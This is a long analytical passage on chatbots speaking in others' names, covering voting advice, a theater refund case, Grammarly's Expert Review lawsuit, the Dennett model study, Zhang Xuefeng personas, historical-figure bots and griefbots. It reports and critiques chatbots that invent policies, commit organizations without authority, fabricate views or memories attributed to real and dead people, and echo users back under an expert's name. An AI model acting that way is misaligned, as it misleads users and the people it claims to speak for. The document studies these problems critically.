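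The best-known test by a regulator examined chatbots' voting advice rather than how they speak for a party. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority compared four chatbots with established voting guides. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots named either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA as the voter's best match in more than 56 percent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80 percent. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) describes the PVV as far right and GroenLinks-PvdA as a green-left alliance. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), the chatbots hardly ever named some other parties, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

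That is a serious fault in a voting guide, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots misstate parties' positions, since a chatbot could describe every party correctly and still match voters to them badly. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of German voters, shows how hard it is to separate bad descriptions from bad matching. The language model recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, while a simple formula based on the parties' positions on three issues recommended it to 19 percent. The researchers say the model may have had different information about the parties or may have used other criteria. They also found that following its advice would have moved just over half of voters to a party closer to their views, and just over 12 percent to one further away.

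An organization may have a legal remedy when an AI system makes false statements about it. In May 2026 a Munich court held a search engine operator directly liable for untrue claims about companies in its AI-generated overviews, which the court treated as the operator's own content (LG München I, 2026). Those overviews were presented as information. If a user asks a chatbot to play a company, the AI provider could at least argue that the user knew it was a performance.

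### Why a good guess is not a position

An organization's positions come from a procedure, such as a board vote, a party congress or a manager signing off on a refund rule. The people behind Peng and colleagues' digital twins held opinions they hadn't told anyone, but an organization has no private opinions, so until someone has gone through the procedure, there is no position for a chatbot to guess. The chatbot can predict, perhaps very accurately, what the procedure would produce, but the organization doesn't yet hold that position.

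Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the most likely official statement of reasons for each. Another language model rated how close the results were to the real statements, and the three best models scored above 4.6 out of 5 overall. They did well on routine bills, such as those that put European Union directives into national law. On politically unusual bills, they gave reasons that sounded plausible but had no basis in the official text. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher for finding the right arguments (4.45) than for getting the facts right (4.09), and it made up some article numbers.

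The exact scores don't mean much, since they come from only 15 bills and an automated judge. The pattern makes sense, though, because much official writing is routine and therefore predictable. But someone reading the model's version can't tell a routine bill from an unusual one. Even if the model comes up with a better argument for a bill than its sponsors did, that argument was not their reason for proposing it.

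I think organizations run largely on habit, and that customers are better off when an experienced clerk can say "we usually refund that" without looking up a board decision. But the clerk is describing a real practice and has usually been trusted to apply it. A chatbot given only the refund page has no information about what the staff usually do or whether it may do the same.

A chatbot can do three different things in an organization's name. It can report a policy by stating what the organization has adopted, which anyone with the document can check. It can interpret a policy by applying it to a case that the wording doesn't clearly settle. Competent people may disagree about an interpretation, so the customer needs to know who has the final say. Or it can commit the organization, for example by promising to pay. That requires more than accuracy, because someone must have given the chatbot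 the power to make the promise.

Companies routinely give such power to employees, and in many legal systems a company can also be bound when its own conduct leads outsiders to believe that an employee has it. A company could likewise let its chatbot approve refunds up to a fixed amount, and a promise within that limit would be a real promise by the company. The Hangzhou ruling seems to leave this possibility open because, according to Sixth Tone, the court noted among other points that the developer had not authorized the system to express intent on its behalf.

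### A refund the policy does not cover

Suppose a small theater runs a chatbot on its website. Under the theater's written policy, customers get a full refund if the theater cancels a performance, and they can exchange a ticket up to 48 hours beforehand if they can't come. A customer writes that the power failed at the intermission and the staff sent everyone home, and she asks for her money back. The policy doesn't cover a performance that stops halfway.

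A bad answer would be: "I'm so sorry your evening was cut short! Under our refund policy, you're entitled to 50 percent back when a performance ends early. You'll have the money within five working days." This invents a rule and commits the theater to a payment nobody has approved, even though it's friendly and the manager might well have chosen the same amount. "Our policy is that we don't give refunds once a performance has started" would also be an invention, and it might do more harm, because a customer who believes it will probably give up and the theater will never hear about the mistake.

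A good answer would be, "I'm sorry your evening was cut short. Our written policy gives a full refund when we cancel a performance, but it doesn't cover one that stops partway. You could argue that the second half was canceled. I can't decide that or promise you a refund, but the box office manager can. Would you like me to send her your request?"

This answer states the rule and what the rule doesn't cover. It offers an interpretation that might help the customer, presents it as an argument she could make, and leaves any commitment to someone who can make one. This is more useful than the bare "I don't have information on that" that New Yorkers got from their city's chatbot. But the chatbot should offer to send the request only if it can reach the manager. Otherwise, it should give the customer a working address.

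The theater could also authorize the chatbot in advance to refund half the price in such cases. The friendly promise of 50 percent would then be correct as worded, provided the theater paid within five days.

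## What happens when a chatbot gives advice under a named expert's name?

An expert can't repair advice that a chatbot gave under her name, because people wanted her judgment on their question and she never saw the question. A theater, by contrast, can honor a refund its chatbot had no right to promise, and the customer gets what she was told she would get.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly gave its paying customers a tool called Expert Review. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin, who later sued over it, learned from a news article that she was one of the experts. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026), by her lawyers Romer-Friedman and Berman, describes what a customer saw. On-screen messages said that Grammarly was "finding experts to review your piece", and then that it was applying ideas from people such as Angwin, with a short biography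 of each. Comments under the experts' names appeared beside passages of the draft, including "Lead with personal stake" under Angwin's. Clicking on a comment opened a fuller suggestion "inspired" by that expert, and another click inserted sample text into the draft.

The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the psychologist Steven Pinker and less famous academics. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) found no sign that Grammarly had asked any of them. Some, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and the writer bell hooks, were dead. According to Futurism, the medieval historian Verena Krebs first drew attention to the tool by posting a screenshot of it offering a review by David Abulafia, a historian who had died in January 2026. Apart from some outdated job titles, the experts' credentials seem to have been real, unlike the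 invented professional licenses at issue in a Pennsylvania lawsuit.

These people's names apparently came from popular language models, rather than being chosen one by one by Grammarly's staff. Shishir Mehrotra, chief executive of Grammarly's owner Superhuman, described the process in The Verge's interview *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me*. The tool in effect asked a model who would be most useful to comment on a piece of writing, then had it use those people's works to produce the comments. Customers couldn't pick a reviewer. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Newton describes trying to get himself as a reviewer and getting other people. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whose name had also turned up in the tool, pasted in many real and fake articles with the same result.

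This made Superhuman's first response to the criticism rather weak. In early March 2026, it offered to remove experts who wrote to a special email address. Writers had no way to check whether the tool was using their names, as a commenter pointed out under Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, and dead experts could not write in. On March 11, Mehrotra announced that the company was disabling the feature, and Angwin filed her suit later that day. Mehrotra apologized for the feature, describing it as little used and built by a product manager and a couple of engineers.

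Mehrotra did not accept that it had impersonated anyone. In his announcement, quoted by Times Higher Education, he said the suggestions drew on public information and were "inspired by the published work of influential voices". In the interview, he said that people who publish online want others to use their work and credit them, and that giving credit requires using a name. He also said that each suggestion linked to a specific work, and that notices at the top and bottom of the panel denied any relationship with the experts. His interviewer, Nilay Patel, whose name had appeared in the tool, remembered check marks beside the names that made them look official. Newton found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page.

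Mehrotra is right that credit requires a name, but Grammarly's comments did more than give credit. When Newton tried the tool on a colleague's report of a protest at OpenAI, a comment under the name of John Carreyrou, who exposed the fraud at the blood-testing company Theranos, recommended opening with sensory details such as "chalk dust in the air". The explanation underneath was that Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* immerses its readers in vivid details. A reader can check that against the book, but the advice to open this particular article with chalk dust is a guess about what Carreyrou would say.

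"Inspired by" could count as a label for such a guess. A Language Log commenter argued that the phrase conventionally means the person did not authorize the product, though he admitted that this might be insiders' jargon. Another replied that Grammarly had attached specific advice to specific people, which is a stronger claim than general inspiration. According to the complaint, customers saw the word "inspired" only after clicking past the name, so someone who read just the short comments could easily have missed it.

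Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent. The suit makes three claims under California and New York law about the commercial use of names, and a fourth for unjust enrichment. Superhuman says the claims are without merit. In June 2026, Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) showed the case assigned to Judge John G. Koeltl in New York, with no coverage after the filing, so Angwin's account of the tool's design and purpose should be read as an allegation. The two sides seem to be arguing about different things. Mehrotra defends the tool against a charge of impersonation, but, as Patel told him, the suit is about using people's names to sell a product without their consent.

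### Bad advice, and advice under the wrong name

Angwin also thought the editing was terrible. LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over "Expert Review" AI Feature* (2026) quotes her as saying that the edits made sentences "worse, more complex", and that she was appalled to have her name on them. These complaints are separate. Without the names, customers would still have paid for poor editing, but nobody would have been misrepresented. Superhuman would still have been using Angwin's name without asking even if the advice had been superb. None of her four legal claims depends on the advice being bad, although the *Class Action Complaint* counts it as an injury that people would associate her with work whose quality she couldn't control.

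Another complaint is that the advice was not what the expert would have said. According to Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, one suggestion under Angwin's name was to add an anecdote about a fictional person. That might be welcome advice for a novelist, but a journalist who followed it would be fabricating, which Angwin says could end a career. Her name makes the advice worse, because a reporter has more reason to trust a tip about reporting if it seems to come from a Pulitzer finalist.

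Even a sensible statement can be misattributed. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) describe how a clickbait website quoted Reuben Binns on whether an AI could replace an actor in the Harry Potter films. The quoted opinion, that robots may mimic emotions but can't feel them as humans do, is an ordinary one. But Binns couldn't remember speaking to the site, which also wrongly listed him at Cambridge instead of Oxford. He and Edwards assume, without proof, that a language model wrote the quotation.

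Grammarly's imitations probably failed because published work doesn't show how someone edits, a problem that a better model wouldn't fix. Patel read out a suggestion made in his name, to raise the stakes of a headline with emotional words, and said he had never given such an edit in over 15 years as an editor. Mehrotra agreed that you can't recover someone's editing style from published work. A finished article doesn't show what an editor cut, which openings she rejected, or what she asked the writer to find out. When Newton edited the protest story himself, he asked whether it could explore the wider backlash against AI, and he and the writer went back and forth for several rounds. Marked-up drafts would record some of this, but few editors publish theirs.

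Most of the evidence about quality is examples chosen by annoyed writers, who had good reason to pick the worst. These examples show that the tool attributed advice to people who reject it, but not how often. Newton thought the Carreyrou suggestion was bland but harmless.

Newton also admits that ordinary chatbots do much the same thing. Anyone can paste in a draft and ask for an edit in the style of Casey Newton, and the chatbot will do it without paying him or mentioning that he isn't involved. He still considers Grammarly's version worse, because the company sold this as a feature built on real people's names. Someone who types Newton's name into a chatbot also knows they have asked for an imitation, whereas Grammarly's customers asked for a review and the product supplied the names. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that this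 was a design choice to make AI feedback "feel more credible".

### What consent changes

Experts don't always object to chatbots that give advice under their names. Researchers in Beijing and Wuhan built a chatbot called "Ask Martin" from the writings of the American psychologist Martin Seligman, at first without his permission or knowledge. When Seligman found out, he was impressed and shared it with family and friends, as Mohar Chatterjee reported in Politico in 2023. The motivational speaker Tony Robbins did object to chatbots in his name on the site YesChat, and his company sued the site's operator in 2025. He had a commercial reason to object, since he sells his own AI coach. Although Seligman later approved of "Ask Martin", its earlier answers were still not things he had said.

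Kaag willingly made a chatbot of himself for the reading platform Rebind. He spent 30 hours recording thoughts and answers to questions about *Walden*, Henry David Thoreau's memoir of life in the woods. He says Rebind pays its commentators under contract and works their commentary into the conversation verbatim, with attribution, as a reader goes through the book. Because he consented, he received payment and had control over the material.

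The chatbot's accuracy comes from the 30 hours of recordings, since Kaag could have consented and still let a model improvise. Even with his exact words, the software has to select a passage that answers the reader's question, and a remark about Thoreau's solitude may mean something different in reply to someone who has just described a divorce. Kaag may also change his mind about *Walden* after the recording. Readers have better reason to trust a chatbot that the expert made himself, so anything it does invent is more likely to mislead them.

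Superhuman now wants experts to build their own agents and keep 70 percent of the revenue. This would address the complaint about names, but whether it addresses the complaint about advice depends on what the experts put in. An editor could correct much of what went wrong with Expert Review by writing down how she edits and testing the agent on drafts she has already worked on. If she only uploaded her collected articles, the agent would have roughly the same material Expert Review had.

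### Telling Dennett from the machine

Unauthorized personas would matter less, at least among readers who know an expert's work, if those readers could spot a fake answer. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested whether they could in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3, which was already outdated when the paper came out, on most of the writings of the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. Dennett cooperated and answered ten philosophical questions. The researchers put the same questions to the model and collected four answers to each, without picking out the good ones. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's.

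| Group | Participants | Share of correct picks (guessing gives 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% |

Experts chose a machine-written answer about half the time, although the researchers had expected them to get at least 80 percent right. The experts did hardly better than the blog readers. Ordinary participants, who had to pick out the answer written by a human philosopher, scored close to chance.

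When participants mistook a machine's answer for Dennett's, that answer may still have represented his views faithfully. Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were pretty good, that a few were nonsense, and that he would have signed on to the best of them. But the participants always had the real answer on the page for comparison, which users of a persona chatbot don't. Without it, even experts might have found it harder to tell that anything was wrong.

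Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can repeat the experiment with new answers from him. Among later tests, Wellyanto and colleagues' side-by-side chats tested manner more than opinions. Li and colleagues' InterviewSim is more relevant to advice because it checks replies against the person's real answers. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so experts today would probably find it harder to pick out the real Dennett by style. They might do better by considering which views the answer would commit him to.

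### The adviser who kept taking clients

Zhang Xuefeng helped Chinese families choose universities and majors after the national entrance exam. Those choices affect what a family spends, where the student lives and which careers stay open. He died on March 24, 2026, and other people were soon offering personas built from his books, interviews and speeches. The writer of one post counted sixteen days since his death.

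Shi and DiFranzo studied how people discussed these personas on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform also known as RedNote. They opened all 472 different posts found in six searches and kept 115 that were directly about the personas. They also collected 773 comments and 159 replies posted underneath. They read this material for recurring themes and did not try to count how many people held each opinion.

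One seller advertised to parents who knew little about admissions and resented what agencies charged. (A 2024 news report had listed packages associated with Zhang's own service at 11,999 and 17,999 yuan.) The seller promised an individual consultation with Zhang at home, and offered to install the persona remotely and explain how to use it. But the advertisement ended by saying that the seller provided only "installation services" and left all decisions to students and parents. Families who bought this got access to a chatbot but had nobody to ask whether its recommendations were good.

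In July 2026, the older sibling of a student described doing that work at home. The household knew little about admissions and had few contacts in the industries the student might enter. The sibling bought the current year's admissions plans and three years of records, nearly 600 scanned pages, and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extract tuition fees, past admission scores and other details. Codex also ran a Zhang-style skill for approaching the choice, which weighed tuition against the consequences of a wrong choice, looked at how ordinary graduates do, and worked backward from likely jobs. The family then considered the student's interests and strongest subjects, and the physical demands of possible occupations.

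The sibling was pleased with the result, mainly because it included programs the family hadn't thought of, in areas such as supply chains and media operations. The extracted data also contained errors, and the sibling stressed the need to check it. When a reader asked how anyone could guarantee the figures, the sibling suggested comparing them with the original PDF. Another reader offered a small payment for help.

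It is hard to tell from this account how much Zhang's persona contributed. The same rules of thumb might have worked as well without the name, and much of the benefit seems to have come from the purchased records and a relative who could run a coding agent. Checking a score against a PDF is also easier than spotting an omission, because a parent who has never heard of a suitable program won't notice that it is missing from the list. One of the researchers had set up a Zhang skill for a younger relative and found its recommendations hard to judge, which they say influenced how they read the posts.

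Another commenter who had used a persona said it repeated the user's own inclination in Zhang's style. If that is common, a family looking for a second opinion may get its own opinion back under an expert's name. Shah and colleagues found that role-play usually makes models less sycophantic, which is some reason to doubt that the problem is common, but they did not test advice to anxious parents.

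The posts Shi and DiFranzo studied are better evidence of what sellers promised and what users worried about than of how well the advice worked. For instance, they clearly show that someone offered a consultation but committed only to an installation, whatever happened to the families who replied. They can't show how many families used a Zhang persona, whether the students got into suitable programs, or whether the advice was better or worse than an agency's. The posts come from one platform with personalized search, the researchers read only the titles and captions of videos, and people who write about a tool probably aren't typical of its users.

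### Keeping a dead expert up to date

Admissions rules and job markets change every year. One commenter expected the persona's expertise to be obsolete within one or two years, and others asked who would keep it current. The creator of one fine-tuned Zhang model had proposed updating it by rewriting other people's experience in Zhang's style. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the persona will give stale advice if nobody updates it, but that anyone who does update it has to decide which new information matters and how Zhang's old commitments apply to it, and the result is then presented as Zhang's recommendation.

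In defense of updating the persona, a commenter fairly noted that the living Zhang would also have become useless if he had only repeated last year's advice, so changing with the times was part of his expertise. But Zhang could explain why he changed a recommendation, whereas someone else has to explain the persona's changes, and it may be unclear what entitles them to do so on his behalf.

The argument is weaker for some updates than for others. An operator can add this year's admission score from an official table, and cite the table, without attributing anything to Zhang. But suppose Zhang had warned poorer students against a certain major because its graduates couldn't find work, and hiring has since recovered. The major now seems like a good choice by his rule of working backward from employment. He might have agreed, or he might have thought the recovery wouldn't last until the student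 graduated, so whoever chooses the persona's answer is the one giving the advice.

*Gray's Anatomy* still carries the name of Henry Gray, who died in 1861, but the title page names the current editors, so readers don't assume he wrote about modern scanning. Shi and DiFranzo propose something similar for expert personas. A service that offers reviewed advice would name a responsible reviewer beside each recommendation, along with the admissions year it applies to and any open questions. It would review the advice again whenever the model or source records changed. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that review costs money and that nobody may be willing to do it for a free skill. In that case, they suggest limiting the persona to helping families prepare their questions.

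Updating can also extend a dead expert's name to subjects the expert wasn't known for. Four posts warned about videos in which an AI Zhang predicted the essay topics of the coming entrance exam. Zhang was known for advising on majors and careers, which is no particular reason to trust a prediction about unpublished exam questions.

### Is a persona just a vivid way to study someone's ideas?

One of Zhang's defenders asked how using a persona differs from studying his books and then advising others. The difference is who is responsible for the advice. A person who has read Zhang's books gives advice in her own name, and can be asked whether a point is Zhang's or hers. Still, teachers do explain dead thinkers by speaking as them, and students may remember an argument better if they have had to argue with it.

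The defense works best when the expert wrote the ideas down. A commenter on Language Log imagined a service that edits drafts according to the rules in Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style*. He thought it should be perfectly legal, with some care over how the service used their names. It would also be honest, because customers could look up the published rule behind any correction. Angwin's articles contain no such rules for Expert Review to apply, so customers who studied its comments were learning about a language model's imitation of her.

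It also matters whether the user can notice mistakes. Most people who want to study an author through a persona are beginners, and in the Dennett experiment even specialists took a machine's answer for Dennett's about half the time. A student could come away with a clear, memorable understanding of a view Dennett didn't hold. The risk is smaller when the persona gives the passage it relies on and drops the role when the student asks whether Dennett really wrote that. Kaag's chatbot avoids much of the problem by using his recorded words.

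Finally, the defense applies much better to learning an expert's ideas than to taking advice. A student who misunderstands Dennett can read the book and correct herself, but one who picks the wrong major because "Zhang" recommended it may lose years. The seller in the study advertised a consultation, not a lesson in Zhang's ideas.

A persona can still be useful when a question goes beyond the expert's books. Suppose a student asks "Dennett" what he meant by the intentional stance, his term for predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. His books explain this, so the chatbot can answer in the first person and name a chapter. Then she asks whether her university should allow an AI tutor with a human name and face. A good answer would be: "I didn't write about AI tutors. In a 2023 article in The Atlantic, I argued against making counterfeit people, meaning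 AI systems that pass for human. You could extend that argument to a tutor with a human face, but that would be a guess, and a tutor that always says it's a machine might be different." She can look up the article, but if she uses the extension in an essay, she will have to argue for it herself.

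## What goes wrong when a chatbot speaks as someone who has died?

When a chatbot speaks as someone who has died, users often can't check its answers against what the person said or wrote. A student can compare a simulated Daniel Dennett's answers with his books, but most people leave much less behind, and users ask even the famous dead about subjects those people never discussed. The consequences of an invented answer also depend on who hears it, for example a class of schoolchildren, a grieving granddaughter or a judge.

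### Historical figures in schools and museums

In January 2023, software engineer Sidhant Chadda released Historical Figures, an app that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to let people chat with thousands of simulated figures from the past. Users soon posted conversations in which a simulated Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, expressed regret for what the Nazis had done to the Jews, and a simulated Henry Ford played down his antisemitism. The real Himmler told SS officers at Posen in October 1943 that the extermination of the Jews was a glorious page in their history, and he left no apology before he killed himself in British custody in May 1945.

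Henry Ford's newspaper, the *Dearborn Independent*, ran a long campaign against Jews in the early 1920s. He signed a public apology in 1927, but in 1938 he accepted a medal from Nazi Germany. A chatbot speaking as Ford that mentioned only the apology would mislead a student, even if it paraphrased the apology accurately. Checking each sentence against the record wouldn't catch this, because the problem is what the chatbot leaves out.

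The remorse the chatbot expressed as Himmler probably came from the model's default views. Companies rightly train language models to condemn genocide, but when a model speaks as Himmler, that condemnation appears to be his own opinion. A student might conclude that he came to regret what he had done, though the evidence shows nearly the opposite.

The same politeness can appear when a chatbot speaks as a victim. SchoolAI, an American company that provides chatbots to schools, had one that spoke as Anne Frank. In January 2025 Henrik Schönemann, a historian at Humboldt University in Berlin, tried it and posted the results. When he asked who was responsible for her death, the chatbot avoided blaming the Nazis and talked about learning from the past instead. The real Anne Frank was angrier. In October 1942, after hearing that the Gestapo was taking away her family's Jewish friends, she wrote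 that there were no greater enemies on earth than the Germans and the Jews.

She also wrote, in July 1944, that she still believed people were good at heart. People quote that line far more often, so a model trained on others' writing about her may well overuse it. The company had a fair reason to want a gentle chatbot, since its users were children. But a pupil who asked that question wanted to know what happened, and a teacher can answer it without being brutal.

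Schönemann's question also had no accurate first-person answer. Anne Frank's last diary entry is dated August 1, 1944, three days before her arrest, and she died in early 1945. A good reply would step out of the role: "Anne Frank's diary ends before her arrest, so she never wrote about this. The Nazis deported her because she was Jewish, and she died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp. Her entry for October 9, 1942, describes how she felt about the deportations of other Jews. Would you like to read it together?"

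Museums have to decide how far to let a character improvise. In 2023 the Musée d'Orsay in Paris let visitors talk to "Bonjour Vincent", a simulated Vincent van Gogh that a start-up had built from his letters. Many visitors asked why he had killed himself. The chatbot would say that he had seen no other way to find peace, and then urge the visitor to hold on to life. The museum had a good reason to want this encouragement, because some of the people asking might have been at risk themselves. But the real van Gogh left no such message to strangers. In a letter from July 1890, the month he died, he told his brother and sister-in-law that he meant his new paintings of wheatfields to express sadness and extreme loneliness, and also what he found healthy and fortifying about the countryside.

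The museum could have given the advice in its own voice and had the character quote the letter. This would have been more accurate but somewhat less lively, and visitors come to such an exhibit for lively conversation. Any rule that limits a character to what the person wrote will have this drawback, because the letters don't answer most visitors' questions. The character would keep declining to answer or reciting passages that only roughly fit. Earlier tests of role-play found a similar trade-off between playing a character well and not making things up. A museum can keep the conversation livelier by having the character ask visitors about the paintings in front of them, which doesn't attribute any new views to van Gogh.

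### What mourners want from a griefbot

A griefbot imitates a dead person for those who knew them. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes start-ups that build griefbots from emails, photos and voice recordings. Anyone can also make one by describing a dead relative to an ordinary chatbot. Most of the people imitated have no books or archives about them, so the only record is what the family has kept and remembers.

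*Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studied how bereaved people react to griefbots. Its 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, had each lost a close relative or friend, some within the past year and some more than 20 years before. In a short survey, each participant described the dead person's personality, way of talking and relationship to them. The chatbot had only this description and what the participant said at the start of the session to work from.

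Each participant then spent about 20 minutes with each of two versions, in random order. In first-person mode, which the researchers call "reincarnation", the chatbot spoke as the dead person. In third-person mode, or "representation", it spoke about the person as a family archivist would. A researcher copied each message from a Zoom chat into ChatGPT, read GPT-4's reply, edited it lightly if necessary and pasted it back. Participants had met this researcher at the start of the session, but the researcher's camera was off during the conversations, so the replies seemed automated.

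Metzger (2026) reports in *Artificial resurrection* that most participants liked the experience, although the researchers had expected them to find it creepy. First-person mode was more popular than third-person. One man said it felt like actually talking with his grandfather, and a woman said it gave her the closure she had needed. Some preferred the distance of the third person, including a woman who said it "felt less like impersonating" and found the first-person version almost too real. Another participant thought the third-person version was more lifelike because it went on at length without inviting a reply, as her grandmother used to do.

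Participants cared most about whether the chatbot sounded like the person who had died. One man's simulated stepfather got his background right but used a greeting the stepfather would never have used, and the man couldn't get back into the conversation. A woman's simulated grandmother used Spanish endearments that her real grandmother wouldn't have chosen. Manning and colleagues conclude that people value emotional accuracy more than factual accuracy.

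The study gives some reason to think that misattribution matters even in private mourning. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or had never learned about the dead person. These questions seem at least partly sincere, but the chatbot's only information about the person was a short description written by the participant. Participants may have complained more about tone than facts partly because they could judge only the tone. They could notice a wrong greeting immediately, but an invented detail about a grandfather's college years would sound plausible to a grandson who had never heard about them.

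Using the third person didn't reliably create distance either. Several participants called the chatbot "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as speaking about that person. One asked, "What would you tell me if you were here?" The chatbot described what his grandfather would have said, and he replied, "That sounds like him." Nobody made the opposite mistake of treating the first-person version as a narrator. People who badly want to hear from a grandparent may not take much notice of even a clear label.

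The sample was small and limited to people willing to try such a system, and each of them used it only once. So the study can show that some mourners find these conversations moving, but not how common this is or what months of use would do. The researchers also never scored the replies for accuracy. A person relayed the replies and could stop a harmful or incoherent one, which a commercial griefbot would have sent, so the chatbot probably seemed better than it would have without the relay. But the relay also meant waiting 60 to 90 seconds for each reply, which probably made the chatbot seem worse. One participant complained that the conversation felt more like email than texting.

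People who only imagine a griefbot seem to worry more about accuracy than people who try one. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* (2026) reports that some participants feared a griefbot would distort who the dead person had been. One doubted that it could represent the dead person's free will, and another called a simulated relative "just a collection of data". The difference may arise because people who dislike the idea are unlikely to volunteer for a session with a simulated parent. Or people may stop thinking about accuracy once they hear a familiar voice.

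### The scarf

Longer use can make invented details harder to dismiss. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a simulated dead person for one month to two years. Most had lost a relative, but others talked to a simulated friend, teacher or celebrity. Seventeen used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot from ByteDance, so they had mostly built these griefbots themselves.

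One participant, a 29-year-old woman identified as S17, showed an old photo to her simulated grandmother. The chatbot replied that the day had been very windy, and that her grandmother had told her to wear her scarf, but S17 had refused and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. S17 didn't remember this, and she told the interviewers she couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had made it up.

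The chatbot almost certainly invented the story, unless S17 had told it the story earlier and forgotten. The photo may have shown a scarf, and a model trained on thousands of family stories can easily make up a plausible one to go with it. But S17 couldn't ask her grandmother whether it was true. Another relative might remember the day, or might only think the story sounds like something the two of them would have done.

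The chatbot could easily have asked S17 what she remembered about that day instead, as a grandmother looking at an old photo might. The question would have kept the conversation warm and in character, and any story that followed would have been S17's own.

The simulated grandmother was already partly S17's creation. S17 had given the chatbot warm memories, her grandmother's illnesses and some regrets from her youth, but had left out private matters because of a saying that families should not make their shame public. Other participants kept correcting their chatbots. One told her simulated father, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Another instead excused his simulated uncle's memory lapses because his real uncle had been old.

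These corrections make the chatbot more like the person the user remembers. A brother or sister may remember that person differently, and nobody else in the family sees the corrections. The woman who corrected her simulated father also said that she would gradually forget his stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. Users can therefore help create a false picture even when the chatbot invents no events.

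Li and Lan describe how conversations first strengthen existing memories, then idealize the dead person, and finally mix in new memories that the chatbot has generated. The interviews illustrate each stage well, but they can't show how often people go through all three, because the researchers interviewed each person only once and had no independent account of the dead to compare with what the users said. They also recruited participants from social media groups about digital mourning, which they think may explain why most of them were positive.

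### Do griefbots distort memory?

Helena Ward, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues that S17's problem is a general risk. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) summarizes her November 2026 paper, "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion". Mnemonic distortion occurs when a griefbot's false statements about a dead person become part of how someone remembers that person. In the worst case, the chatbot's version replaces the memories the user wanted to keep.

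A griefbot may repeat what the dead person wrote, extend their views to a new subject, or make things up, all in the same style and under the same name. Ward calls this boundary conflation, and compares it to reading a biography of an author you know well. Much of the book matches what you already know, so you trust the parts that are new to you. If someone has added invented passages without marking them, you will probably absorb those too.

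Ward gives three reasons why users of griefbots are especially likely to do this. People tend to overestimate how accurate language models are. They also treat something that responds to them as more capable than something that doesn't. And grief can make it harder to think clearly.

Ward argues that users of these chatbots get information even if, as some say, they only want to feel close to the dead person. If you ask your simulated father about today's news, you come away with a belief about what he would have thought. A photo can't have this effect, because it contains no new claims about him.

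Ward claims that griefbots add a distinctive risk of distorting memories of the dead, because the user didn't write the false material and can't easily check it. Ward accepts that people also distort these memories without any help, and that imagining a dead parent's reaction can change how we remember them. In Pillay's *'The Dead Have Never Been This Talkative'*, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus recalls that her grandfather yelled at her grandmother all the time, and that after he died he became the most wonderful man in the world.

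That difference is real, though perhaps smaller than it sounds. A sister's story about your mother may also be false and hard to check, but you can ask her how she knows, and you know she was there. S17's chatbot was never with her grandmother on a windy day, but it described the day as if it had been.

There is experimental evidence that chatbots can plant false memories, though from a very different situation. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and had some of them answer questions from a chatbot, including five misleading ones. The chatbot produced more than three times as many immediate false memories as the control condition, and 1.7 times as many as a survey. It misled people in 36.4 percent of their responses. A week later, the number of false memories hadn't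 fallen, and the people who had used the chatbot were still more confident in theirs than the control group was in its own.

These questions were misleading on purpose, while a griefbot misleads by accident and perhaps much less often. But the participants had only just watched the video, and mourners are often trying to recall events from decades ago and hear the false detail from a chatbot that sounds like a witness. Nobody has yet shown whether these differences make false memories more or less likely overall. A direct test would ask mourners to write down what they remember before they start using a griefbot, keep the chat logs, and check months later whether their memories included details the chatbot had invented.

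According to SmarterArticles, Ward thinks the risk depends on how developers design the systems. Some existing products avoid most of it. *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (2026) describes HereAfter AI, where people record stories about their lives and relatives later ask questions that the system answers from those recordings, and StoryFile, which does something similar with video. Such a system can still pick a story that doesn't fit the question, but the dead person did tell the story. But people have to make the recordings while they are alive, and many who want a griefbot are grieving for someone who never did.

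### The case for comfort

Many psychologists now think people can grieve healthily without letting go of the dead. Under the theory of continuing bonds, which Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman set out in a 1996 book, people commonly keep some relationship with the person they have lost, and this can help them. For example, they visit graves, talk to photos, cook a mother's recipes and listen to old voicemails.

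In *Communing with the dead online* (2022), the philosophers Krueger and Osler argue that chatbots could help some people maintain a bond with someone who has died by preserving "habits of intimacy". People who are close develop routines, such as telling each other about their day, and lose these when one of them dies. A chatbot can take part in such a routine to some extent, which a photo can't. Krueger's father died while the two were working on the subject, and Krueger told Coda Story that he wanted more active ways of keeping his father present in his life.

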